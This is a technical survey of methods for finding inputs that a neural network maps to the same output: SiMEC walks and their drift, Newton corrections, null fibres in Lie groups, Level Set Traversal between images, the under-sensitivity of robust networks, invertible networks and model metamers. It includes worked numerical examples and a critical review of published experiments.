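The function f(x, y) = x² + y² shows how a finite step changes the output. Its equivalence classes are circles around the origin. At (1, 0), where the output is 1, the null direction is (0, 1). A step of length d in that direction leads to (1, d), where the output is 1 + d². By symmetry, each such step adds exactly d² to the output from any point on any circle.

| Step length | Steps | Path length | Output at the end |
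|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 10 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 10 | 1.1 |
| 0.001 | 10,000 | 10 | 1.01 |

For a fixed path length, drift is proportional to step length, so reducing drift tenfold takes ten times as many steps. For any smooth output, a null step of length d along a unit vector v changes the output by about ½d²vᵀHv, where H is the output's matrix of second derivatives. This change is the same for v and −v, so choosing the direction at random doesn't make the errors cancel unless the class curves one way along some null directions and the opposite way along others.

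Benfenati and Marta show the same effect in a trained network in the second paper of their series. They trained a small two-input network to compute exp(x² + y² − 2), whose classes are again circles, and started the walk from (0.25, 0.25). With 1.5 million steps of 0.000002, the output stayed at 0.154072, with errors below about 10⁻⁶. This is consistent with the d² rule, by which those steps would raise the exact function's output by about 9 × 10⁻⁷. With 150 steps of 0.05, the walk followed the circle only at first and then drifted away from it. For these steps, the rule predicts that x² + y² grows from 0.125 to 0.5, which doubles the radius.

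They also ran the short steps on a badly trained copy of the network. The walk traced an egg-shaped curve while the output stayed at 0.141256. The curve correctly described the network but not the target function, and shorter steps didn't change it. Anyone who compares a walk with ground truth has to separate errors in what the network learned from errors in the walk itself.

To monitor drift, they add up the *energy* of the walk, which is the sum of the squared pullback lengths of its steps. They prefer it to pseudolength, which requires taking the square root of each squared length, because rounding can make a squared length slightly negative. But the printed algorithm computes each step's energy with the metric at the start of that step. The step is a null direction of that metric, so its energy is zero apart from rounding. On the circle, the step from (1, 0) to (1, 0.1) has zero energy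 by this measure, although the output rises by 0.01. It is safer to run the network at each new point and compare its output with the output at the start of the walk.

The published SiMEC algorithm doesn't compute the change in the probabilities or stop the walk when that change grows, so the bound that Benfenati and colleagues state depends on the steps being short enough.

### Correcting the output after each step

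Shorter steps only slow the drift, whereas a correction can remove it. After each step, we measure the *residual* r, the current output minus the output at the start of the walk, and then make the smallest move that cancels r to first order. For a single output with gradient J (a row vector), this move is

Δ = −r Jᵀ / ‖J‖².

This is one step of Newton's method, in the form Bradshaw uses for his own search. It points along the gradient, at right angles to the null directions, so to first order it doesn't undo the walk's progress.

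On the circle, a first step of 0.1 leads to (1, 0.1), where the output is 1.01 and r is 0.01. The gradient there is (2, 0.2), so Δ is about (−0.00495, −0.0005). This correction reduces the error from 0.01 to about 0.000025, and a second would reduce it to about 10⁻¹⁰.

Because r always refers to the starting output, the errors don't build up. With one correction per step, the output after 100 steps of 0.1 is still about 1.000025, compared with 2 without corrections. Without corrections, we would need about four million smaller steps to cover the same distance with the same accuracy.

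A correction needs only one extra forward pass if we reuse the gradient (2, 0) from the start of the step. The corrected point is then (0.995, 0.1), and the error is again 0.000025. With several outputs, the correction is −J⁺r, where J⁺ is the pseudoinverse of the Jacobian. The singular value decomposition that gives the null directions also gives J⁺.

Corrections can become too large when some singular values are tiny, because the pseudoinverse divides by them. A residual of 0.001 along a direction with singular value 10⁻⁶ produces a step of length 1,000, far beyond the range where the linear approximation holds. For a confident classifier, we can avoid the problem by holding the logit differences fixed instead of the probabilities.

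### How far does a random walk get?

A walk can stay in its class and still end up close to where it started. If it takes 1,000 steps of 0.01 in independent random directions on a flat class, most of the movement cancels, and it typically ends 0.01 × √1,000, or about 0.3, from the start. A walk that keeps the same direction ends 10 away. The random walk would need a million steps to get that far, and each step requires a new Jacobian. Drift out of the class builds up with every step regardless of direction, so a random walk accumulates as much drift as a straight walk with the same number of steps but ends much closer to the start.

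In the third paper of their series, Benfenati and Marta defend random walks by arguing that a walk rarely revisits the same image. For the handwritten digits of MNIST, they estimate the probability of a revisit at about 0.06%. This is about the same as the chance of stepping straight back, which is 1 in 1,548 on a grid with 774 dimensions. However, a walk can stay very close to an image without ever returning to it.

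SiMEC's steps aren't necessarily independent, since they depend on which eigenvectors the solver returns. If the solver returned the same 775 null vectors with the same signs every time, the walk would slowly advance along their sum and end about 0.5 from the start instead of 0.3.

For f(x, y, z) = x² + y² + z², the null space at (1, 0, 0) is the plane of vectors whose first coordinate is 0. A solver might return (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) as its basis, or (0, 0.6, 0.8) and (0, −0.8, 0.6). Both span the same plane, which turns smoothly as the point moves, but the solver's basis may jump from one step to the next. Benfenati and colleagues write that the null eigenvectors depend smoothly on the point. They can be chosen that way locally, but a numerical solver won't necessarily do so. Following "the second eigenvector" from point to point therefore can't be relied on to keep a walk going in a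 consistent direction.

We can keep a consistent heading by projecting the previous heading onto the new null space and rescaling it to length 1. After a step of 0.1 along (0, 1, 0), the walk is at (1, 0.1, 0), and the new null space contains the vectors perpendicular to that point. Projecting (0, 1, 0) onto it and rescaling gives about (−0.0995, 0.995, 0), which turns the heading just enough to follow the sphere. As the steps shrink, the path approaches a *geodesic* of the class, the closest thing to a straight line on a curved surface.

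A walk along a geodesic gets far but explores only one curve, and on a closed class such as a sphere it eventually loops back. A compromise is to add a little randomness to the heading before projecting it. If successive headings have a correlation of 0.99, a walk of 1,000 steps of length 0.01 on a flat class ends at a distance of about 4 from its start.

### Tracing a whole curve

When the network has one output fewer than it has inputs, the null space is generally a line, and a walk can trace the entire class. Benfenati and Marta treat this case in their second paper. The null eigenvector of length 1 is unique except for its sign, but the solver can flip the sign at any step and send the walk back the way it came. They therefore compare each new eigenvector with the previous one and reverse it if the angle between them is more than 90 degrees, which is the one-dimensional version of projecting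 the heading.

One of their test networks predicts the temperature of one mole of an ideal gas from its pressure and volume. Its equivalence classes should be isotherms, curves along which pressure times volume is constant. The walk started from 0.03 cubic metres and 175,000 pascals, where the temperature is about 630 K. It approximately followed the correct isotherm when the network's training loss was 0.000002, but not when the loss was 0.0011.

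Their other tests concern the edge of the training region. For a network trained on exp(x² + y − 2) over a square, the classes are parabolas that extend beyond the square. The traced curve soon departed from the true parabola outside the square, because the network had not been trained there. Benfenati and Marta suggest either stopping at the edge or projecting each point back into the square. Projection moves the walk off its class, and they note that the energy then no longer measures accuracy.

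Stopping a walk at the edge of the permitted region can hide part of a class. In another experiment, a binary classifier learned to tell points above the curve y = sin x from points below it, and the aim was to map every input that the classifier gave a probability of more than 90% of being above the curve. The search traced one class with SiMEC, moved to a neighbouring class with SiMExp, and repeated these steps. The resulting map had a gap between about x = 0.2 and x = 2.2. The search had stopped at y = 1, and SiMExp's path met the classes that cover the gap only above that line. Extending the search to y = 1.5 filled the gap. A connected class can be split into separate pieces within the permitted region, and a walk that never leaves the region reaches only one of them.

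### Crossing the kinks of a ReLU network

For larger classes, Benfenati and Marta's third paper extends the walk by moving along a random combination of the null eigenvectors instead of a single one. The paper doesn't specify how to draw the coefficients. It also suggests ending the walk once the energy falls below a threshold, but the inequality must be the wrong way round, since the energy starts at zero and grows.

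The other extension is to networks with kinks. For the single unit ReLU(x − y), each class is a line where x > y. Where x ≤ y, the output is 0 and the whole half-plane is one class. A finite step can carry a walk from one kind of class to the other. There is one null eigenvector on the lines and there are two in the half-plane, so the method counts null eigenvectors at each step and stops if the number changes.

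The count doesn't change for leaky ReLU, which has a small non-zero slope for negative inputs. For such functions, they stop the walk when any entry of the metric itself changes by more than a threshold. They suggest setting the threshold to the step length times the layer's largest Lipschitz constant. This check compares n² entries at every step. In high dimensions, they think it may be better to skip the check, because numerical error already blurs neighbouring classes together.

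If the output of interest is the activations of a single ReLU layer, stopping at kinks is correct, because crossing one changes which units are non-zero. This rule is too strict for the output of a deeper network. For example, f(x, y) = ReLU(x) + y equals 1 on the line y = 1 − x for positive x and on the line y = 1 for negative x. The two pieces meet at (0, 1), so the class is one connected path with a bend. A walk that stops at the bend, where the metric jumps, finds only one of the pieces. Benfenati and Marta split such classes because they remove the points where the network isn't differentiable before defining the classes.

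The corrected walk needs no special handling at the kink. From (0.05, 0.95), a step of 0.1 along (−1, 1)/√2 crosses the kink to about (−0.02, 1.02), where the output is 1.02. The gradient there is (0, 1), so one correction brings y back to exactly 1. Projecting the old heading onto the new null space then gives the direction (−1, 0), and the walk continues along the second half. Between kinks the classes are flat, so null steps there cause no drift. A step that crosses many kinks at once may need several corrections or a shorter step.

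The third paper first tests single units. With ReLU(x − y), walks of 5,000 steps traced a line on the active side. On the inactive side they wandered over a small part of the half-plane, and three runs from the same point took different routes. With three inputs, a plane fitted to the points of a walk on the active side was parallel to the unit's boundary, as expected.

Benfenati and Marta ran a more realistic test on a convolutional network with 98% accuracy on MNIST. They report that after 1,000 steps with δ = 0.0001, the network assigned all the images from one walk a 99.78114% probability of being a 0, and all those from another a 99.63834% probability of being a 5. With the same settings, SiMExp turned a 4 into an image with about a 70% probability of being a 9. If every direction had length 1, these walks could have moved the image by at most 0.1, which would hardly be visible. But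 the printed algorithm doesn't rescale its random combinations, so the real steps may have been much longer than δ. Anyone repeating the experiment would first need to add this rescaling.

The last test used hourly records from a power plant. The network predicted energy output from temperature, exhaust vacuum, air pressure and humidity, and its prediction stayed at 469.69 megawatts along a walk of 1,000 steps. These tests show that the method works with very short steps, but not how long the steps can be.

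### Searching within a group of transformations

An unrestricted walk through pixel values or atomic coordinates can produce inputs that no longer resemble an image or a molecule. Bradshaw instead allows only changes that belong to a *Lie group*, a family of transformations with continuous parameters, such as the rotations of three-dimensional space. His *null fibre* at an input x is the set of transformations that leave the model's output at x unchanged.

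Let v contain the parameters of a transformation, with v = 0 meaning no change. For rotations, v has three components, which give the axis and the angle. Let ψ(v) be the model's output after applying that transformation to x. The method then has three stages:

1. Compute the gradient of ψ at v = 0. This takes one backward pass through the model, plus one cheap matrix product for each parameter.
2. Choose a vector v₀ at right angles to this gradient. The transformation it describes leaves the output unchanged to first order, but v₀ may be large, so the actual error can be too.
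3. Correct v₀ with repeated Newton steps, using the formula given earlier with ψ in place of f. If a step fails to reduce the error, halve it and try again.

If the group consists of all translations of the input, the method is the same tangent step and correction as on the circle. But it takes one large step, so it can land on a separate piece of the preimage. Repeating the method with small steps would make it a traversal.

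According to Bradshaw, finding each transformation takes roughly ten model evaluations, whatever the dimension of the group. In his test on QM9, a collection of small organic molecules, finding 100 rotations took 2,935 forward and backward passes, or about 29 each. The model predicted a molecule's energy from its raw coordinates, so rotating the molecule would normally change the prediction. The method found rotations of 45 and 189 degrees that left the prediction unchanged to within 10⁻¹² and 10⁻¹⁰ electronvolts, respectively. The best of 10,000 random rotations changed it by 0.19 electronvolts.

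Bisection works better than random sampling for finding a rotation that preserves the prediction. If one rotation raises the prediction and another lowers it, some rotation on any continuous path between them leaves it unchanged. Repeatedly halving the path finds a rotation that keeps the prediction within 0.01 electronvolts of its original value in about twenty evaluations, without gradients.

This weakens the proposed use of fingerprinting, in which a model's owner proves access to it by producing null-fibre transformations on request. The fingerprints do distinguish models. Rotations that did not change one network's predictions shifted those of a second, trained identically except for its random seed, by a median of 401 electronvolts. Bradshaw argues that someone without access to the model's gradients would need a number of samples that grows in proportion to the precision required.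 With the halving method, the number grows only with the logarithm of the precision, so anyone who can query the model could pass the test.

He also proposes uses in data masking and privacy. For example, a hospital could send a transformed scan to an outside diagnostic service and get the same answer as for the original. How much the transformation hides depends on the group. Rotating a molecule hides its orientation but not the distances between its atoms.

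Möbius transformations, which stretch and shrink regions of a sphere while preserving angles, conceal more. Bradshaw painted MNIST digits onto a sphere and looked for strong distortions by sampling transformations at random instead of using Newton's method. He required only that the predicted digit stay the same, and he found such a distortion for all 200 test digits. The accuracy of a separate classifier, trained on undistorted digits to simulate an eavesdropper, fell from 99.5% to 54%. An eavesdropper who trained on distorted digits might do considerably better.

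## Can the walk be steered towards a chosen image?

SiMEC picks its directions at random, so it will almost never show whether a network treats one particular image like another. Level Set Traversal instead walks from a *source* image towards a chosen *target* image from another class. At each step it moves towards the target as directly as it can without lowering the network's confidence in the source class.

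### One step with small numbers

Let x be the current image, x_t the target, and g the gradient of the loss with respect to x, where the loss is minus the logarithm of the confidence in the source class. Each iteration has five steps:

1. Take the difference Δ = x_t − x.
2. Remove its component along the gradient, which leaves Δ − cg, where c = (g·Δ)/‖g‖².
3. Multiply the result by a small factor η.
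4. Add a confidence step s, which points against the loss gradient and moves no pixel by more than ε.
5. Stop if the confidence is now more than δ below its value at the source. Otherwise, continue from the new point.

The update is therefore

x_new = x + η(Δ − cg) + s.

This is the earlier projection onto null directions, except that it projects Δ instead of a random vector and removes only one sensitive direction. At each iteration, the algorithm updates the confidence step s by subtracting εg from its previous value and clipping each entry to between −ε and ε, which stops s from fluctuating too much.

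In an example with the logistic unit from the first section, whose output is 1/(1 + exp(−(3x₁ + 4x₂))), the source is (0.2, 0.1), with output 0.73, and the target is (1.2, −1.9), with output 0.02. Then Δ is (1, −2) and g is about (−0.81, −1.08). The component of Δ along g is (−0.6, −0.8), and removing it leaves (1.6, −1.2). With η = 0.1, the walk moves to (0.36, −0.02), where the output is still 0.73. A step of 0.1Δ, straight towards the target, would have lowered it to 0.62. With ε = 0.01, the confidence step adds (0.008, 0.01), which raises the output to about 0.74.

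Without the confidence step, the walk in this example would approach (1.8, −1.1), which is 1 away from the target, compared with 2.24 at the start. It would get no closer because the rest of the way lies along the gradient. In a 224 × 224 colour image, the gradient is one of 150,528 directions, so usually a much smaller share of the original distance remains.

Balasubramanian and colleagues used η = 0.01, ε = 0.002, δ = 0.2 and 400 iterations for ImageNet, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Each iteration needs one gradient, whereas SiMEC needs the whole Jacobian. A batch of 100 images took 102 seconds on one GPU.

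### What stays the same along the way

The walk keeps confidence in the source class from falling, but doesn't stop it from rising. Unlike the Newton correction described earlier, the confidence step always pushes it upwards. On a robust ResNet-50, for example, the average confidence was 0.88 at the source images and 0.93 along the straight lines from them to the endpoints.

The probability not assigned to the source class can shift freely among the other classes. When confidence in the source class is 0.99, only 0.01 remains, so the full distribution can hardly change. At 0.76, the average for one of the robust networks below, nearly a quarter of the probability could shift to the target's class.

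The stopping rule doesn't always keep the label the same either. One robust CIFAR-10 network gave its source images an average confidence of 0.63, and the tolerance in that experiment was 0.25. A walk could therefore continue until confidence fell to 0.38, where another class may already have a higher score. Balasubramanian and colleagues report that they rarely saw large drops.

Holding the full distribution fixed on ImageNet would require removing up to 999 sensitive directions from Δ, which would still leave almost all of the 150,528 input dimensions. Each step would then need about a thousand backward passes.

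### From a goose to a terrier, and 5,000 other walks

The walk from a goose to a Scottish terrier in the first section used a normally trained ResNet-50. The conference slides for *Exploring Blind Spots of Vision Models*, by Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues, give confidences of 0.997 for "goose" and 0 for "Scottish terrier".

To check that this pair wasn't special, Balasubramanian and colleagues picked one image each of a goose, a Scottish terrier, a meerkat, an academic gown and a cleaver, and used every image as a source for each of the other four. All 20 walks ended at images that were almost indistinguishable from their targets, while the network remained confident in the source class. The same held for an adversarially trained ResNet-50, though some of its images kept faint traces of the source. (*Adversarial training* adds adversarial examples with their correct labels to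 the training data, and I'll call the resulting networks robust.)

For the main measurements they took about 1,000 ImageNet source images with five random targets each, and ran the walks on standard and robust versions of ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, a small vision transformer. They then tested the network on images the walk had not visited:

- **Straight lines.** They blended each source image into each of its endpoints and averaged the confidence in the source class.
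- **Triangles.** They took a source and two of its endpoints as corners and averaged the confidence over 66 evenly spaced blends of the three.

The experiments on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32-pixel photographs in ten classes, used 1,000 source images with nine fixed target images, one standard WideResNet and three robust ones.

| Network | Distance from endpoint to target | Confidence at source | Confidence along lines | Confidence over triangles |
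|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 0.008 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| ResNet-50, robust | 0.029 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| DeiT-S, standard | 0.011 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| DeiT-S, robust | 0.046 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| WideResNet, standard (CIFAR-10) | 0.020 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| WideResNet, three robust (CIFAR-10) | 0.109–0.127 | 0.63–0.75 | 0.77–0.88 | 0.79–0.89 |

Distance here is the root-mean-square difference per pixel value, so 0.008 is about two of the 255 brightness levels in an ordinary image file.

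The projection hardly slows the walk down. With η = 0.01, fading the source into the target without the projection would shrink the remaining distance to 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, of its value every 100 steps. In a separate test on 500 images, the walks shrank it at the same rate, and were 0.141, 0.052 and 0.019 from their targets after 100, 200 and 300 steps. So a walk from a goose to a terrier is nearly a crossfade between the two photographs, with a small added pattern that keeps the network's output at "goose".

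That small pattern is still essential. With ε set to 0, the walks ended an average of 0.093 from their targets instead of 0.008, presumably because drift lowered the confidence until it triggered the stopping rule. An ε of 0.0002, a tenth of the usual value, was enough to reduce the distance to 0.007.

### How star-like are the superlevel sets?

A set is *star-like* if it contains a point from which a straight line to any other point in the set stays inside the set. A five-pointed star is star-like because its centre is such a point. A disc is also star-like, but a ring is not. Balasubramanian and colleagues infer that superlevel sets have a "star-like substructure", with the source image at the centre and an arm reaching towards almost any image of any other class.

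The standard ResNet-50 fits this picture well. Its confidence averages 0.96 along the arms but only 0.56 over the triangles between them. If the 66 blends form the usual triangular grid with 11 points to a side, 21 of them lie on the two arms, and the other 45 average only about 0.37. Confidence also tends to be either high or very low. About 51% of the triangle is within 0.1 of the source's confidence, and only 54% is within 0.3. Extending an arm slightly past its endpoint makes the confidence collapse.

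However, any collection of straight lines from one point is star-like, so the interesting finding is that the lines exist and reach so close to unrelated images. The experiments don't show that the whole superlevel set is star-like around a given photograph. For that, confidence would also have to stay high along the straight line to every other goose photograph. Vrabel and colleagues found barriers between photographs of the same class, which suggests that it often doesn't.

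Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest that the arms can stay straight over long distances because many directions leave the output unchanged in several of the network's linear regions at once. In a ReLU network, a direction must meet one condition in each linear region to leave a single output unchanged there. A line that crosses n regions therefore still has at least 150,528 − n directions that are null in all of them, provided n is less than 150,528. The near-crossfade is a simpler explanation for part of the effect, since following a walk that barely leaves the straight line already checks most of that line.

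### Is the endpoint just an adversarial example?

An obvious objection is that the long walk is a roundabout way of producing an ordinary adversarial example, since the final image is the terrier photograph plus a small perturbation. Researchers have known for over a decade that small perturbations can make a network classify a terrier as a goose.

This is an accurate description of the endpoint. In the logistic example, (1.8, −1.1) is the nearest point to the target that produces the source's output, so it is the target's smallest adversarial perturbation at that confidence. The ImageNet walks come close to this. With η raised to 0.05, the crossfade leaves practically nothing of the source after 400 steps, and the endpoints were on average 0.004 from their targets, or about one brightness level. Confidence along the straight lines back to the source still averaged 0.985.

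Balasubramanian and colleagues reply that ordinary adversarial examples lack these straight lines. They took 1,000 pairs of images and used targeted attacks to change the first image in each pair until the normally trained ResNet-50 gave it the second image's class. Some attacks targeted the class directly, and others targeted the second image's activations at a hidden layer. They then blended each attacked image into the genuine image of that class. The median confidence in the class was high at both ends but fell to almost zero in between. When the blends started from endpoints of Level Set Traversal instead, it stayed close to 1 throughout.

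The high barriers that Vrabel and colleagues measured between photographs and adversarial examples show the same collapse, and they used it to build a detector. The detector looks for a barrier on the line between an image and a fixed reference photograph of the predicted class. On CIFAR-10, it identified examples from the Carlini–Wagner attack, one of the harder attacks to detect, with 93.7% accuracy.

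The reply shows that a single faint pattern, faded in together with the terrier, keeps the network's answer at "goose" for the whole crossfade, a property that standard attacks don't produce by accident. Perturbing the terrier alone wouldn't guarantee it.

This doesn't show that the endpoints belong to the goose class any more deeply than other adversarial examples do. Standard attacks aren't designed to keep the line to a particular photograph free of barriers, so it's unsurprising that they don't. A fairer comparison would be with an attack that perturbs the target directly while penalising low confidence along the line. If that attack succeeded as often as the walk, the walk would be one convenient search method among several.

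Connectedness doesn't separate the two kinds of image either. Vrabel and colleagues could still join ordinary adversarial examples to real photographs by paths with several bends, so both kinds can lie in the same connected region as a real goose. The endpoints of Level Set Traversal differ because they have a straight path to a goose photograph, though perhaps only to the one where the walk started. Running the barrier detector on these endpoints with other goose photographs as references would show whether they have straight paths to geese in general.

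### When robustness turns into blindness

Adversarial training makes a network less sensitive, to stop small perturbations from changing the label. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, argued that this can make a network too insensitive. A robust network should give the same label to every image within some distance ε of a training image. If people would put one of those images in another class, such a network must mislabel it. A smaller ε avoids this but leaves the network sensitive to larger changes that shouldn't affect the label. For example, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple can change a photograph by the same Euclidean distance as noise that people can't see.

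We might avoid this problem with a measure of distance that always places images of the same class closer together than images of different classes. But building one is as hard as solving the original task, because we could use it to classify any image by finding its nearest labelled neighbour.

Tramèr and colleagues tested this on MNIST, the only dataset for which networks were then robust to large perturbations. To edit a digit automatically, they found the closest training digit of another class, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and moved the original towards it within the permitted distance. They also edited 50 digits by hand, and asked 40 people to label both kinds of edit. When each pixel could change by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new digit for 37% of the automatic edits and 88% of the manual ones.

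One defence was mathematically proven to classify 87% of the test digits correctly even if each pixel changed by up to 0.4. Its labels matched people's on only 63% of the automatic edits (the paper's introduction gives 60%) and 12% of the manual ones. We'd expect the same percentages from a network that always keeps the original label, because people gave a new label to 37% of the automatic edits and 88% of the manual ones. This network kept the original label for 96% of the automatic edits.

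The proof is valid, but for these images it guarantees that the network gives the wrong answer. It also makes a traversal unnecessary. The images within 0.4 of a digit form a box, and a straight line between any two points of a box stays inside it. So for every digit the proof covers, the label stays the same along the straight line from the original to any permitted edit.

Networks without a defence have the same weakness to a lesser degree. When edits of up to 0.3 per pixel changed the label people gave an image, an undefended network gave the new label 33% of the time, and one trained to resist changes of that size never did. This rate fell steadily as Tramèr and colleagues trained networks against larger perturbations. Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training data helped, but the networks trained against large perturbations still did worse than the undefended one.

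They attribute the failure to shortcuts in the data. In MNIST, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue that a digit is an 8, and small changes to each pixel barely affect that number. A network can therefore stay accurate and robust on the test set while ignoring changes that turn one digit into another.

Later work found the same problem in photographs. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues ran a small human study on attacked CIFAR-10 images. People scored only about 90%, because roughly a tenth of the images no longer fitted their original labels. A network with a perfect score on that benchmark would be too invariant on those images.

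### Do robust networks have larger blind spots?

Balasubramanian and colleagues conclude from their triangles that adversarial training makes under-sensitivity worse. The evidence for ResNet-50 is good, because average confidence over the triangles rises from 0.56 to 0.83 with adversarial training, even though the robust network is less confident at the source.

The robust network's higher triangle confidence could come partly from its walks stopping further from their targets, since shorter arms make high confidence easier to reach, but that doesn't explain the whole difference. When the standard ResNet-50 stopped after 200 steps, it was still 0.052 from the target and its triangle confidence was 0.70. The robust network got closer to the target, at 0.029, and still scored higher, at 0.83.

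The other networks give weaker support. Robust DeiT-S has lower triangle confidence than the standard version and exceeds it only in the share of the triangle within 0.3 of the source's confidence (76% against 73%). On CIFAR-10, the robust networks score about the same as the standard one, although their endpoints are more than five times as far from the targets. The robust networks do keep nearly all of each triangle within 0.1 of the source's confidence, compared with 81% for the standard network, but for the least confident of the three, this means a confidence threshold of only about 0.53.

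It is also harder to make a robust network classify a clean image of a terrier as a goose. Robust networks' endpoints are further from the target on every architecture, and those of the robust DeiT-S contain visible traces of the source.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) strengthen this second point in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They studied the set of all images to which a network gives one class a confidence above 0.9, a superlevel set that they call a perceptual manifold. They started from random noise, climbed the gradient until the confidence passed the threshold, and counted how many directions the resulting images spread over. They measured this with the participation ratio, which is Chung and Kim's effective-rank formula with the variances of the images along perpendicular directions in place of singular values.

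The answer was about 3,060 out of 3,072 for a standard CIFAR-10 network, about 250 for the most robust of the 18 networks, and about 10 for real photographs of one class. On ImageNet, it was over 130,000 out of 150,528 for a standard ResNet-50, and again lower for robust networks.

These figures measure spread and aren't strictly dimensions. A confidence above 0.9 is an inequality, so a small enough change in any direction preserves it, and the set has all 3,072 dimensions for every network. The figures also depend heavily on the starting noise. A million samples of pure noise would score about 3,063, so the 3,060 mainly reflects how little the images had to move. That still supports the main conclusion of Salvatore and colleagues, that in a standard network almost any image lies very close to the confident region of every class. In more robust networks, images had to travel further to reach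 these regions, whether they started as noise or as photographs. This agrees with the longer distances that remained between Level Set Traversal's endpoints and their targets.

These results are compatible with those of Tramèr and colleagues, who looked only at the neighbourhood of a real image. Robust training can shrink a class's region overall while making the network insensitive to every change close to a training example.

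The result also depends on which output is held fixed. Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier evidence that, in robust networks, it is hard to find two images that look different but have nearly the same logits, although the label often stays the same when it should change. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* found a more complicated pattern for individual units. It changed an image's activations at one layer as much as possible while keeping a later unit's response the same, and had people classify the resulting images. For robust networks, the images became much harder to recognise when the changes were made in deep layers, whereas standard networks showed the opposite trend.

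Newer kinds of vision model than those in the 2023 experiments have similar blind spots. *Are Vision Transformer Representations Semantically Meaningful?* (2025) reports that, in several transformers for medical imaging, an unnoticeable change to one image can make its representation match that of a very different image. Salvatore and colleagues also tested CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a caption. They searched for images that scored at least 0.6, about twice what a real photograph gets for a simple caption such as "an image of a cat". They found them for "a photo of a bedroom" and for a string of random letters, and in both cases the images looked like noise.

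## Can equivalent inputs be found without following a path?

A walk takes many short steps and only reaches inputs connected to its starting point by a path of constant output. Other methods search directly for a different input with the same output. They can jump between separate equivalence classes, but most can't show how one equivalent input changes into another.

### Running the network backwards

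An ordinary classifier discards information at many of its layers, so it has no inverse. Jacobsen and colleagues built one, the *fully invertible RevNet*, that keeps all the information until the final step. It outputs as many numbers as it takes in, and different inputs always give different outputs. A fixed set of the output numbers, one per class, serves as the logits, and the rest don't affect the predicted class.

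Most layers of this network split their input into two halves, leave the first half unchanged, and add to the second half an amount computed from the first. We can undo such a layer by computing the same amount again and subtracting it. The computation can be as complicated as we like, because we never have to invert it.

For example, a network with inputs x₁ and x₂ might return two numbers: x₂ + x₁², which the classifier reads, and x₁, which it doesn't. The input (1, 2) gives 3 and 1, and the input (2, −3) gives 1 and 2. To combine the number read from the first input with the unread number from the second, we set x₁ = 2 and solve x₂ + 4 = 3, which gives (2, −1). The classifier reads 3 for both (2, −1) and (1, 2), and finding the new point took one backward calculation, without search or drift.

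Jacobsen and colleagues did this with pairs of handwritten digits and pairs of ImageNet photographs. They combined the logits from one image with the unread numbers from another, and inverted the combination. The results looked like the image that supplied the unread numbers, apart from occasional coloured artefacts. They could therefore make almost any picture produce almost any set of logits. The network classified ImageNet photographs about as well as a ResNet18, with an error rate of 29.5% compared with 30.4%. The error rate for a ResNet50 was 24.7%.

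The unread numbers also contained enough information to identify a digit. A second classifier trained only on them had a test error of 0.34%, slightly lower than the 0.39% from the network's own logits.

Jacobsen and colleagues attribute the problem to the standard training loss, which rewards logits that predict the label but does not encourage the network to use every feature that predicts it. Their example is a classifier that separates points on two spheres in 100 dimensions, with radii 1 and 10. It can ignore the last coordinate and still classify almost perfectly, because the other 99 are nearly always enough to identify the sphere. But changing only that coordinate can then move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the classifier's output.

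To fix this, they train the second classifier alongside the network and penalise the network whenever that classifier succeeds. On MNIST, swapping the unread numbers then changed a digit's style but not its identity. The second classifier's error rose to 27.7%, but it still identified about 72% of the digits, where guessing would get about 10%, so their description of the problem as fixed seems too strong.

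In an invertible network, any two inputs with the same logits are also connected by a continuous path of constant output. We get this path by keeping the logits fixed, moving the unread numbers in a straight line from one input's values to the other's, and inverting every point. In the small example, the path from (1, 2) to (2, −1) is the curve (t, 3 − t²). Jacobsen and colleagues show sequences of images along such paths for digits. Every logit preimage is therefore a single equivalence class, although the path between two images may pass through impossible pixel values.

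This method doesn't work on a standard ResNet or transformer, which has no inverse and doesn't collect the information it discards in one place where we could swap it. Results from an invertible network may not carry over to other kinds, so Jacobsen and colleagues also tested a ResNet152. They changed an image by gradient descent for 3,000 steps until its 1,000 logits approximately matched those of an unrelated image. This produced the same kind of mismatch between picture and logits, but it is weaker evidence that the network ignores large changes, because the resulting image may be an ordinary photograph with a faint added pattern, like the endpoints of Level Set Traversal.

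### Turning noise into a match

Psychologists use the word *metamers* for stimuli that are physically different but look the same to people, such as two mixtures of light that produce the same colour. A *model metamer* is an input built to produce the same activations in a network as a reference input does.

To make one, we choose a layer k and a reference image x*, start from random noise, and change the pixels by gradient descent while the network's weights stay fixed. If F_k(x) is the list of activations at layer k, a typical loss is

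L(x) = ‖F_k(x) − F_k(x*)‖² / ‖F_k(x*)‖².

The loss is zero when the image's activations exactly match the reference's, and the network then gives both the same label. Each step needs only one forward and one backward pass, however many units the layer has, whereas finding null directions for the same layer requires its whole Jacobian. Errors don't build up, because every step compares the image's activations with those of the reference.

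In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023), Feather, Leclerc and colleagues used a loss of this kind to test whether networks ignore the same differences as people do. They made metamers from successive layers of five standard ImageNet classifiers, and later of five more trained on larger datasets. About 20 people in each experiment then sorted the images into 16 categories.

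People recognised metamers from early layers fairly well, but their accuracy fell with depth and was close to chance (about 6%) for the last layers. The networks recognised the metamers as well as they recognised the original photographs. Many of the metamers from late layers looked like noise.

A failed search could produce the same result, since an image that doesn't match the reference wouldn't be expected to look like it. Feather and colleagues therefore kept a metamer only if the network gave it the same label as the reference and its activations matched the reference's far better than those of random image pairs match each other, on three measures. The metamers' activations typically had a correlation close to 1 with the reference's. The small remaining differences in match quality didn't predict which metamers people could recognise.

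The pattern also held for four networks trained without labels, for networks trained to rely less on texture, and for two speech networks. The speech networks' late-layer metamers sounded like noise to people trying to identify which of 793 words they were hearing.

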